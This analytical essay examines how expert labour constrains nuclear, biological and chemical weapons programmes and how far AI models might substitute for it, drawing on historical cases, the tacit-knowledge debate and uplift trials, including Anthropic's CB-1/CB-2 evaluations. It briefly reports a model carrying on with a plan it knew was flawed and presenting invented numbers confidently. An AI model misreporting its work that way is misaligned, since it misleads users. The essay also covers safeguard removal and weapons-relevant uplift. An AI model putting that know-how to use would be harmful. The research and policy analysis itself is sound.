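Frank also doubted that stolen blueprints would be enough for another country, because understanding is much harder to transfer than documents. So the experiment and the sociologists' history conflict less than they seem to. By the 1960s, a few good physicists could work out a basic design from the open literature, but in every case whose details are known, turning a design into a reliable weapon still took a large staff. An AI model that could only do the physicists' work would therefore replace the smallest part of a state's weapons workforce.

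A terrorist group might need less expertise than a state, because it would probably have to steal or buy its fissile material rather than build a reactor or an enrichment plant. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a group with fissile material would need only ordinary tools and public knowledge to make a crude bomb. Other specialists disagreed. Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, in which he still considered a terrorist bomb possible but said it would require people thoroughly informed in several fields, some of them with hands-on experience. MacKenzie concludes that nobody can be certain, because no one is known to have tried. Selden thought late in life that a group could do it if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

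### Kemp's small teams

Uranium enrichment used to be the strongest case for needing an enormous workforce, but R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks it no longer is. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could now make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He based this on the history of some twenty national programmes, interviews with technical directors and formerly secret government studies. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes him as saying that "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year.

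In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites Kemp's finding that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. If that is right, Khan's customers could in principle have managed without him, and export controls can delay a determined state but not stop it. Kemp accepts that controls slow a programme, since a state that develops its own machines must also find its own mistakes. He wants governments to give more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

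Kemp's argument is mostly about enrichment rather than building the bomb itself. Many of the countries on his list, such as Italy and Sweden, were also industrial states with good engineers and no reason to hide most of their work. Even with stolen designs, Pakistan took about ten years. A few dozen people can be enough if they are the right people and their organisation lets them work.

Kemp told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions.

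### Money without management

The political scientist Jacques Hymans built a theory on this difficulty in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He started from the observation that nuclear programmes had become slower, even though the technology was older and better known. The successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and the few successful ones that began later took about seventeen. Most of the later programmes failed.

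Hymans blames the way many later governments treated their scientists. Good research depends on professional habits such as reporting bad results, arguing with superiors and staying with a problem for years. A ruler who governs through favours and fear tends to set impossible deadlines, promote the loyal and punish whoever brings bad news. The scientists respond by exaggerating their progress and protecting themselves. More money can make this worse, because it brings more attention from the ruler. His main examples are Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which failed, and China, a poor country that succeeded because its leaders mostly left the scientists alone.

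The theory does not easily explain North Korea, which has tested six nuclear weapons even though few people would expect its scientists to have much professional independence. Stalin's programme also succeeded despite treating its staff harshly. Foreign attacks, sanctions and tighter export controls may also explain part of the delay after 1970. Still, Hymans gives a plausible reason why Iraq finished so little despite buying so much. His theory also complicates hopes and fears about AI, because a model might give an honest technical opinion in a laboratory where the staff are afraid to, but someone would still have to pass it on to the ruler.

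Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar view of biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. Living organisms vary and deteriorate, so a procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in the next. In the large programmes, progress depended on stable teams whose members had worked together for years and talked to colleagues in other specialities. Staff at Stepnogorsk, a Soviet plant in what is now Kazakhstan, had the written procedures of an established military site but still needed experienced colleagues from elsewhere and several more years of work.

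Secrecy makes it harder for weapons experts to work together. Staff in a covert programme work in small groups that are not allowed to talk to each other, have to move when discovery seems likely, and cannot ask outsiders for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found these problems in the Iraqi and South African programmes and in a terrorist group, and concluded that estimates based on equipment and published science overstate what such actors can do. Her cases all predate current AI, and it is now disputed whether AI models can teach some of the laboratory skill that such actors lack.

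### Aum Shinrikyo

The terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had advantages that few non-state groups have ever had, including thousands of followers, its own buildings and, as a registered religion, considerable protection from the police. *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's essay on AI and biological risk, puts the cult's wealth at an estimated $1 billion and lists doctors, engineers and microbiologists among its members.

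Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone. In 1993 the cult sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Olvera describes mistakes at several stages, any of which might have ruined the attempt. The cult's specialists had scientific training but no experience of these tasks, and they did not recognise the errors in time to correct them.

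The chemical programme, led by a chemist with a graduate degree, did better. Cult members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing thirteen and injuring thousands. The cult had spent heavily on a factory to make sarin in very large quantities, but the factory never worked as planned. It rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and used a small, impure batch.

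Aum is only one group, and an eccentric one. A reader with laboratory experience, commenting on Olvera's essay, called the cult's failure "freakish incompetence" and doubted that others would repeat it. The reader also cited the Rajneeshee commune in Oregon, which made about 750 people ill in 1984 by contaminating restaurant food. Nobody died, and the attack needed much less skill than anything Aum attempted. A lack of expertise is a greater obstacle to ambitious attacks than to simpler ones that can still cause harm.

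Aum's record can support either side of the argument about AI. The cult had the money and educated staff to use good advice, and a knowledgeable assistant might have helped them catch some of their errors. But the cult was also impatient, secretive and obedient to a leader who set impossible goals, and advice might not have changed any of that.

### Experts as a check

Those who run a weapons programme also have to trust their experts, who can refuse the work, leave, or tell a journalist or a foreign government about it. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. Mordechai Vanunu gave the *Sunday Times* photographs of Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1986, after working there as a technician. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how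 large the programme was.

Rotblat's departure did not slow work on the bomb, because others could do his job, and Israel kept its weapons after Vanunu's disclosures. Pasechnik's disclosures achieved more, because Britain and the United States used them to press Moscow for access to Soviet biological weapons sites. Disclosure seems to matter more than refusal, at least in a large state that can replace people. A small group is more exposed to disclosure, since a single informer may be enough to end its plans, and Aum killed a member who wanted to leave.

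Experts can also spread weapons by ignoring their employers' rules, as Fuchs and Khan did.

Even loyal staff are a risk to a secret programme, because outsiders may notice the hiring, housing and supplies they require. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that American intelligence could follow South Africa's small covert programme in reasonable detail. A small centrifuge plant is otherwise hard to detect, so the number of people involved may be one of the few clues to its existence. Software that did some employees' work would reduce that number, leaving fewer people who could object or inform. This would help the proliferator even if the software were no better than the people it replaced.

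### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Governments have occasionally tried to control expert labour directly. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists were paid late or no longer earned enough to live on. Western governments worried that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The US Department of Energy began its own programme in 1994 to fund civilian projects and eventually create commercial jobs.

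The Department of Energy said that its programme had engaged more than 16,770 scientists. In a 2007 report, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined 97 projects with about 6,450 participants and found that more than half of the participants had not claimed any experience with weapons. Some money had therefore gone to scientists who had little to offer a proliferator, although a research team may need such colleagues to keep operating.

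Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tried to measure the programmes' effect on scientists in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), which surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, and those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. People who say they would consider such work may never take it, and scientists who win grants may differ in other ways from those who do not, but the result is at least what the programmes' designers had hoped for.

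The mass departure of Soviet weapons scientists that governments feared does not seem to have happened. Physics Today asks where new nuclear programmes found their staff if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons designers. It is hard to know how much the payments helped, since many scientists also had families, pensions and patriotic reasons to stay, and Russian security services were watching them.

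A few cases still caused concern. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert had helped Iran with work relevant to a nuclear weapon. Dennis identifies him as a former Soviet weapons scientist and says that the American programmes apparently missed him. The man told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear scientist.

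## How AI could replace expert labour in a weapons programme

The staff of a weapons programme read, calculate, repair, teach, manage and buy. AI can do more of the work in some of these jobs than in others. Whether a novice, an organised group or a state gains from it depends on what they already have.

### Reading and calculating

A weapons programme needs people who can find the relevant published research and judge which of it to believe. Models are already good at finding it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, contrasts getting a full synthesis from one question with "trying and probably failing" to collect the pieces by searching. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) judged that public models added nothing meaningful to what an attacker could find on the internet,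 but the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts.

Judging the research is harder to delegate to AI, because a novice may miss errors in both the published work and the model's output. Novices may save the most time, but scientists working just outside their speciality probably benefit most, because they know enough to suspect such errors.

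Models come closest to replacing an employee outright in calculation and software, where they can write a program, run it and correct it within minutes. A weapons simulation is harder to correct because its accuracy depends on measurements. The American designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed could compare their programs with decades of test results, which a new weapons programme lacks. Most of the nuclear specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey agreed that AI could help with design simulations if the user had good data, but much of that data is classified. Established nuclear powers would gain little because they have already refined their designs. A state new to the work could gain more, especially if it stole data. Bajema and Zarka warn that weapons laboratories become more exposed to theft as they digitise their records. A terrorist group that wants a crude device has little use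 for simulation.

Biologists use specialised software such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched its database for a protein she half remembered and could make little of the results. A chatbot could explain the terms to her, but she would still have needed more expertise to do anything with the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to start running such tools and explaining the output in ordinary language. That would remove one reason for hiring a specialist.

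### Diagnosing failures and training staff

Libya had centrifuges but struggled to make them work. A model can list the likely causes of a fault, suggest a test to tell them apart and revise the list based on the result. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, compares people who use such help to "vibe coders", who know little about programming and build an app by describing it to an AI model. The comparison overstates how much a novice could achieve, because software fails within seconds and costs almost nothing to run again, whereas a failed centrifuge or laboratory culture may use up days and scarce material without revealing the cause.

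In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists tested. But the test describes each problem in writing, whereas a novice in a laboratory would have to notice the fault, describe it accurately and carry out the repair. The main beneficiary is therefore likely to be a state or group that has technicians and instruments but few experienced people, as is often the case for customers of a supplier network.

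Training recruits takes experts away from their other work, and a new programme may have no experts to teach them. A model can teach the scientific background to any number of recruits in their own language. But American weapons designers who already had that background still needed years of practice under seniors who reviewed their proposals. A model could imitate such reviews only if its developers had records of past decisions and the reasons for them, and those records are secret or were never made. States therefore gain more from AI teaching than lone novices do, because they can give recruits laboratories and years of practice.

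### Managing and buying

The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey expected AI to have its largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation. Götting thinks researchers understand the operational side of a biological attack less well than the laboratory side, which most tests of AI models cover.

Inside a programme, a model could keep schedules, track supplies and compare the results of different teams. Comparing results might matter a good deal in a secret programme, where security rules keep the teams apart. A team could learn from a model with access to everybody's records that another team had already solved its problem. But a security service might forbid combining the records, because they would be very valuable to a spy or a hacker. Managers would still have to settle quarrels and decide when to abandon a failing line of work. States and large groups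 have the most to coordinate. A lone attacker has no staff to manage, but a model might make it easier to keep a long project in order.

A model can help with procurement by searching catalogues, translating, comparing specifications and writing business letters. Bajema and Zarka add that it could help a buyer pose as a legitimate company, although their respondents thought that sellers' checks and the models' mistakes would limit this. A person or firm still has to hold the bank account and take delivery. This requirement favours supplier networks, which already have companies, warehouses and customers.

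AI could save labour on buying equipment, but some of that labour may be needed again to make the equipment work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that export controls force covert buyers to collect equipment from many sources, and that the pieces may not work together. Engineers then have to experiment to make them compatible. An AI model that chose compatible parts would help, but only if those parts were for sale.

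### Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words

All of these jobs use some skill that nobody has written down, and the main dispute is whether a model can supply it. Brent and McKelvey, writing for the research institute RAND, argue that analysts should stop assuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this line of argument in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, without naming them.

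Brent and McKelvey hold that knowledge, by definition, stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on their paper. They divide a technical project into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can give guidance in words on each.

Unwritten skill may still be teachable, since experts leave a lot unwritten because they have no reason to write it down. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, treated the ability to troubleshoot experiments as partly tacit and tested it with written questions. After o3's result in virology, Götting concluded that people call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many separate facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. But guidance on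 every part of a task does not guarantee that a person can perform it, and someone who knows exactly how to measure out a tiny volume of liquid may still do it badly.

Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist, killed 77 people in July 2011, eight of them with a bomb he had built alone. He had no real scientific training and learned the chemistry from the internet. In his notes he described practical constraints, choices between alternatives and repeated troubleshooting. Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

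Breivik's case shows that a determined person can sometimes replace an apprenticeship with reading and persistence, but it is weaker evidence about biological weapons. It is a single success, and doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. Biological weapons also pose difficulties other than complexity, because living organisms vary and die in ways that bottled chemicals do not. Breivik also succeeded without AI. If the internet of 2011 was enough, the knowledge barrier was already low, which makes it harder to explain why biological attacks have remained so rare. Either very few people wanted to carry one out or something other than knowledge stopped them, and both explanations leave less for AI to change.

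Finally, Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They did not test whether anyone could follow it, and scientists had long since published descriptions of such work. The exercise does show that the models, including the open-weight Llama, would discuss the subject at length. In an earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they also criticise existing tests for overlooking the help that models give to people who are already skilled. Most other writers on the subject agree that models help such people.

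Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this kind of argument reduces tacit knowledge to laboratory tips. She accepts that tips are one form of it and that colleagues can put them into words. But an experiment may also succeed because of habits the scientist is unaware of. Stable teams build up communal knowledge that no single member has, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations add their own habits in how they divide work and pass on results. Instructions must also suit the place where people use them, because the water, equipment, ingredients and staff differ from those of the laboratory where the instructions were written.

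Her main example is again Stepnogorsk, where production of the Soviet anthrax weapon took five years. Even after visiting scientists filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the process to the plant took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. A model might have done part of the visitors' work, since they presumably answered many questions in words. It might also have shortened the three years by suggesting which experiment to try next, but the staff would still have had to run them all. Local adaptation is therefore the stronger half of her argument.

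The weaker half of her argument is that AI instructions can contain critical errors which a non-expert will not recognise. This objection loses force as models make fewer such errors. Stepnogorsk was also a military plant with military standards, whereas a terrorist group might settle for a small quantity of poor material. She would answer that even this takes several skills, because the organism has to survive production, storage and release, and that a lone attacker is unlikely to have them all.

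Brent and McKelvey make it hard to keep treating experts' unwritten advice as a dependable barrier, but they do not establish that this advice was what most would-be attackers lacked. Laboratory trials can settle more of this question than definitions can. In a trial with 153 novices, reported by Transformer, AI models from mid-2025 gave no significant help with the core tasks.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical work

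Bajema and Zarka's survey had about 150 questions. Between 17 and 53 specialists, most of them from the United States and allied countries, answered each core question. Their answers are informed opinion, not measurement, but they are useful for comparing the three kinds of weapon because the survey asked about each stage of work separately.

For biological weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect the greatest uplift to go to "mid-level proliferators", meaning scientists who know biology but not weapons, and to state programmes designing new agents. AI helps most with early research, where civilian science has produced large amounts of data, and least with turning an organism into a weapon, which has few civilian uses and therefore little data for a model to learn from.

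Attackers have less reason to use AI to invent new chemical weapons, since the known agents already work and most attackers prefer familiar methods. Bajema and Zarka think AI would be more useful for planning production and finding ingredients, mainly to people with some training in chemistry. Automation has advanced more slowly in chemistry than in biology, so people still have to handle the toxic materials.

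The basic science of nuclear weapons is in the open literature, but the decisive details are secret. A model trained on public text has therefore learned the basic science, which was never the main obstacle. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help more if combined with robots and 3D printing. This might let a new nuclear state make some components, though not the fissile material, with fewer people and in less space.

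Automated laboratories could change this assessment more than better chatbots would. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel lists among current worries "cloud laboratories", which run experiments on remote instructions, since a customer would not need manual skill. Transformer reports that many biological tasks still involve too many steps to automate completely. Bajema and Zarka add that automation creates a need for new tacit knowledge, because somebody has to learn how to run the machines. But they expect the need for human skill to fall faster if models match human knowledge in every field and can control capable robots.

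### What smaller teams would change

Bajema and Zarka list smaller teams among the economic forces that could reshape biological and chemical weapons work, and lower personnel costs among those affecting nuclear work. A smaller team may help a programme more by reducing the number of people who could expose it than by saving money. If each member of a project has a one per cent chance of informing on it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will inform is 63 per cent with 100 members and 18 per cent with 20. The figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the example shows how quickly the risk of exposure can fall as a team shrinks.

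How far AI could shrink a weapons team depends on the jobs its members do. In R. Scott Kemp's small centrifuge plant, a model that replaced half the engineers would hardly reduce the total staff, because most of them are technicians who do manual work. But engineers are harder to find and more likely to understand what the plant is for. A manager can tell a technician that the product is reactor fuel or a vaccine, but an experienced scientist will often realise that this is false. Replacing experts would therefore remove some of the people best placed to object, even if most of the workforce stayed. Some technicians might still object, as Mordechai Vanunu did when he disclosed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme.

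A weapons programme that needed fewer experts would also have fewer recruits for other governments to detect. Intelligence services can watch for specialists who change jobs, stop publishing or travel to unexpected places. Payments like those to former Soviet weapons scientists would achieve less if a proliferator could use software instead of hiring experts. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, a tactic that works only if the victims are difficult to replace.

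In the smallest projects, AI might remove the need for colleagues altogether. Breivik's case shows the advantage of this, since he worked alone and no accomplice could report him. A biological project that once needed three or four people with different training would become much safer for its organiser if one person could do it with a model's help. Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about whether one person could.

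A smaller team also has disadvantages for its leader. The Manhattan Project could replace Joseph Rotblat when he left, but losing one member of a team of five could end the work. Each member would also know more of the plan and so could reveal more of it. Using a commercial model also involves an outsider, the model's developer, unless the team runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

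Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has warned about biological and chemical weapons for years (Fortune, 2026). In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that mass killing requires both ability and motive, and that one person seldom has both. Somebody able to release a plague is probably disciplined and has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill but lacks the skill and patience. Amodei argues that a capable model would close this gap by guiding him through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support guides a customer through a computer repair.

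Amodei mentions exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent letter bombs for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher apparently responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. He mistakenly calls Seiichi Endo the cult's leader. Endo was its virologist, and Shoko Asahara led it. Amodei argues that even these people did not manage an attack with a contagious agent.

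If ability and motive are unrelated, the number of people with both rises in proportion to the number with ability, so the argument holds even if skilled people are as murderous as everyone else. The rarity of attacks by experts is not reassuring in itself, because even a low rate could produce many attackers if far more people had the ability. Transformer notes, in apparent rebuttal, that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedical science, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest in modern American history. But suppose about 200,000 people have earned such doctorates since 2001 and one person with comparable training has carried out an attack. The same rate among 100 million users of a capable model would give 500 attackers, although a rate based on one case is a very weak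 basis for a forecast.

The calculation leaves out that Ivins, besides his training, had a job in a government laboratory and access to anthrax, neither of which a chatbot provides. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

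Another reply, from an article by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, is that terrorists are often well educated, yet since the attacks of 11 September 2001 they have only experimented with crude weapons of this kind. Amodei answers that difficult attacks select for ability, so those who succeed will look educated even if most people with the motive are not. This accounts for the successful attackers, but it explains less well why groups that already had engineers and doctors did not try harder. Those groups may have lacked interest or materials rather than expertise.

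Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. A biological attack might infect the attacker, cannot easily target particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Mass murderers also tend to copy one another's methods. Amodei calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because motives change and ideological terrorists can be patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible, but he expects the danger to build up over several years and millions of users.

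Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, object to policy based on this kind of reasoning, though they do not name him. Both have long experience in American arms control and chemical and biological defence. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled attacks distract officials from weapons that states have already built or used, such as the chloropicrin that Russia uses in Ukraine. They concede that the concern may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment before it displaces existing concerns. They also suggest that Anthropic add specialists in biological weapons to its national security advisory council. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts roughly this kind of assessment. It converts the results of AI tests into estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and compares them with those of six subject experts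 and five experienced forecasters. It also says that the evidence behind them needs to improve.

Amodei's argument fits lone attackers best, because states and supplier networks have never needed one person to have both the ability and the motive. Khan had the expertise and wanted money and prestige, while his customers wanted the weapons. A government can likewise employ scientists who would never start a war themselves. For such buyers, AI would mainly make expertise cheaper and easier to hide. Whether they want a weapon depends on other factors. Cross and Carus (2025), writing about states and biological weapons, weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic interests.

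## What experiments show about AI help to novices and experts

Amodei's argument and most of the replies to it depend on how much a model improves what people can do. Researchers have begun to measure this with uplift studies, which compare people who use AI with similar people who do not. Most public results concern biology, a few concern chemistry, and almost none concern nuclear weapons.

### How an uplift study works

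In an uplift study, as in a drug trial, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. Both groups do the same tasks, but only one can use AI models. The other is the control group. Random assignment spreads talent and earlier training roughly evenly between the groups, so a large enough difference in results probably comes from the AI.

The control group needs access to search engines, textbooks and videos, because an attacker without AI would still have them. Without these tools, the study would overstate how much the model adds to what is already available. Researchers must also decide whether to leave the models' safeguards on. Tests with safeguards on measure the danger of a commercial product, while tests with them off show what someone could do with a stolen model or an open-weight model retrained to stop refusing.

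An experiment's endpoint is the result that researchers measure, such as a score on written questions, an expert's rating of a plan, or a finished product in a laboratory. The choice of endpoint can determine what the experiment finds, because a model can write a participant's answers but cannot do the manual work.

Two studies published in February 2026 reached very different results, largely for this reason. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with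 a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was the trial with 153 novices that Transformer reported. It measured their performance in laboratory work and found no significant benefit from LLM assistance on its main measure.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. AI models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests earlier that year. A co-author explained in a piece published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that nobody knew whether this would let a novice do laboratory work they otherwise could not.

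The participants had almost no laboratory experience, although most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups, with 76 in the internet group and 77 in the AI group. The AI group could use the internet as well as the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters turned off.

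Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but no methods, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main endpoint in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one later.

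Four of the 77 participants with AI got that far (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

On individual tasks, the AI group usually did somewhat better. The largest difference was in growing cells, a routine laboratory skill, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 participants who had attended nearly all the sessions, but leaving out the others weakens the protection random assignment gives against pre-existing differences between the groups. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

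Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a participant who fails an early step cannot complete the later ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance.

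Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed at a task without AI, the central estimate implies that about 28 per cent would succeed with it. They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI gave any benefit. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial had produced too few successes, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had registered.

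The participants' behaviour gives some idea why the models helped so little. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 questions or instructions a day, but those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was right about as often. During the trial, the AI group's opinion of the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have been useful.

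The results also provide mixed evidence on the dispute about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a skill experts had expected to require a teacher. Yet most participants in both groups failed the other core tasks.

### What the result can exclude

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. On the main endpoint, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded, this interval corresponds to a success rate of between just under 2 per cent and about 17 per cent for the AI group. The trial is therefore compatible with AI considerably reducing a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it.

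Hong and colleagues calculated how likely their trial was to miss a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and if it had tripled the odds, about a 73 per cent chance. The trial was large enough for the success rates they had planned for, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the work was much harder than they expected.

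Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, and the trial showed that 27 per cent was far too high. They may still have been right that AI would roughly double the success rate, because the trial's uncertainty interval includes a ratio of that size.

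The result does count strongly against a very large effect from these models. A tool that let most novices finish the work would have produced dozens of successes in the AI group instead of four. The pooled estimate also makes an average benefit above 2.62 times unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected some people with better laboratory skills to fail for other reasons or never to attempt an attack.

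The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and ingredients, and the participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all of this, probably in secret. But the participants could not study between sessions or ask anybody for help, and they had to stop after about 156 hours, while a patient attacker could continue for a year.

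The models are also old. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial, and its successors are a good deal better. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. There also seems to be no public trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists at the bench, which is a serious gap because they are better placed than novices to use a model's advice and more likely to be working for a state programme.

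### What Anthropic found with newer models

The evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from the companies that make them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. Each group in that trial had eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. This threshold mainly concerns novices and small groups. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed for work on new types of weapon, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.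 This is close to a test of whether AI can replace the expert labour of a state's weapons programme.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) reports tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public and offered Mythos, which has fewer filters, to vetted partners. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, although it finds this hard to judge with full confidence. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

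One of the trials behind this statement compared seven PhD chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. The model users did better, and Anthropic rated the uplift as moderate. With three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad participant could have changed the result considerably. The plans were plausible on paper but had physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve.

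In a biological trial, five teams each included a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no control group, so the reported uplift depends on the participants' own estimates of what they could have done without the model.

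The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

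Anthropic concluded that the model might have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to establish this. Even if specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance about one time in five. All six teams also had access to the model, so the exercise could not measure the specialists' advantage without it. The estimate of time saved is informative, but it concerns writing a plan that nobody carried out.

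The model was better at tasks with a definite answer than at producing new ideas or strategic judgement. It scored 0.56 on the virology test that o3 had done well on in 2025, while experts averaged 0.22. Reviewers had to correct optimistic plans, and the model sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but carried on with it. It presented invented numbers as confidently as real ones, so users had to recalculate them. Anthropic found that the model gave more help to people who already knew more. Bajema and Zarka's specialists similarly expected well-resourced states to gain the most.

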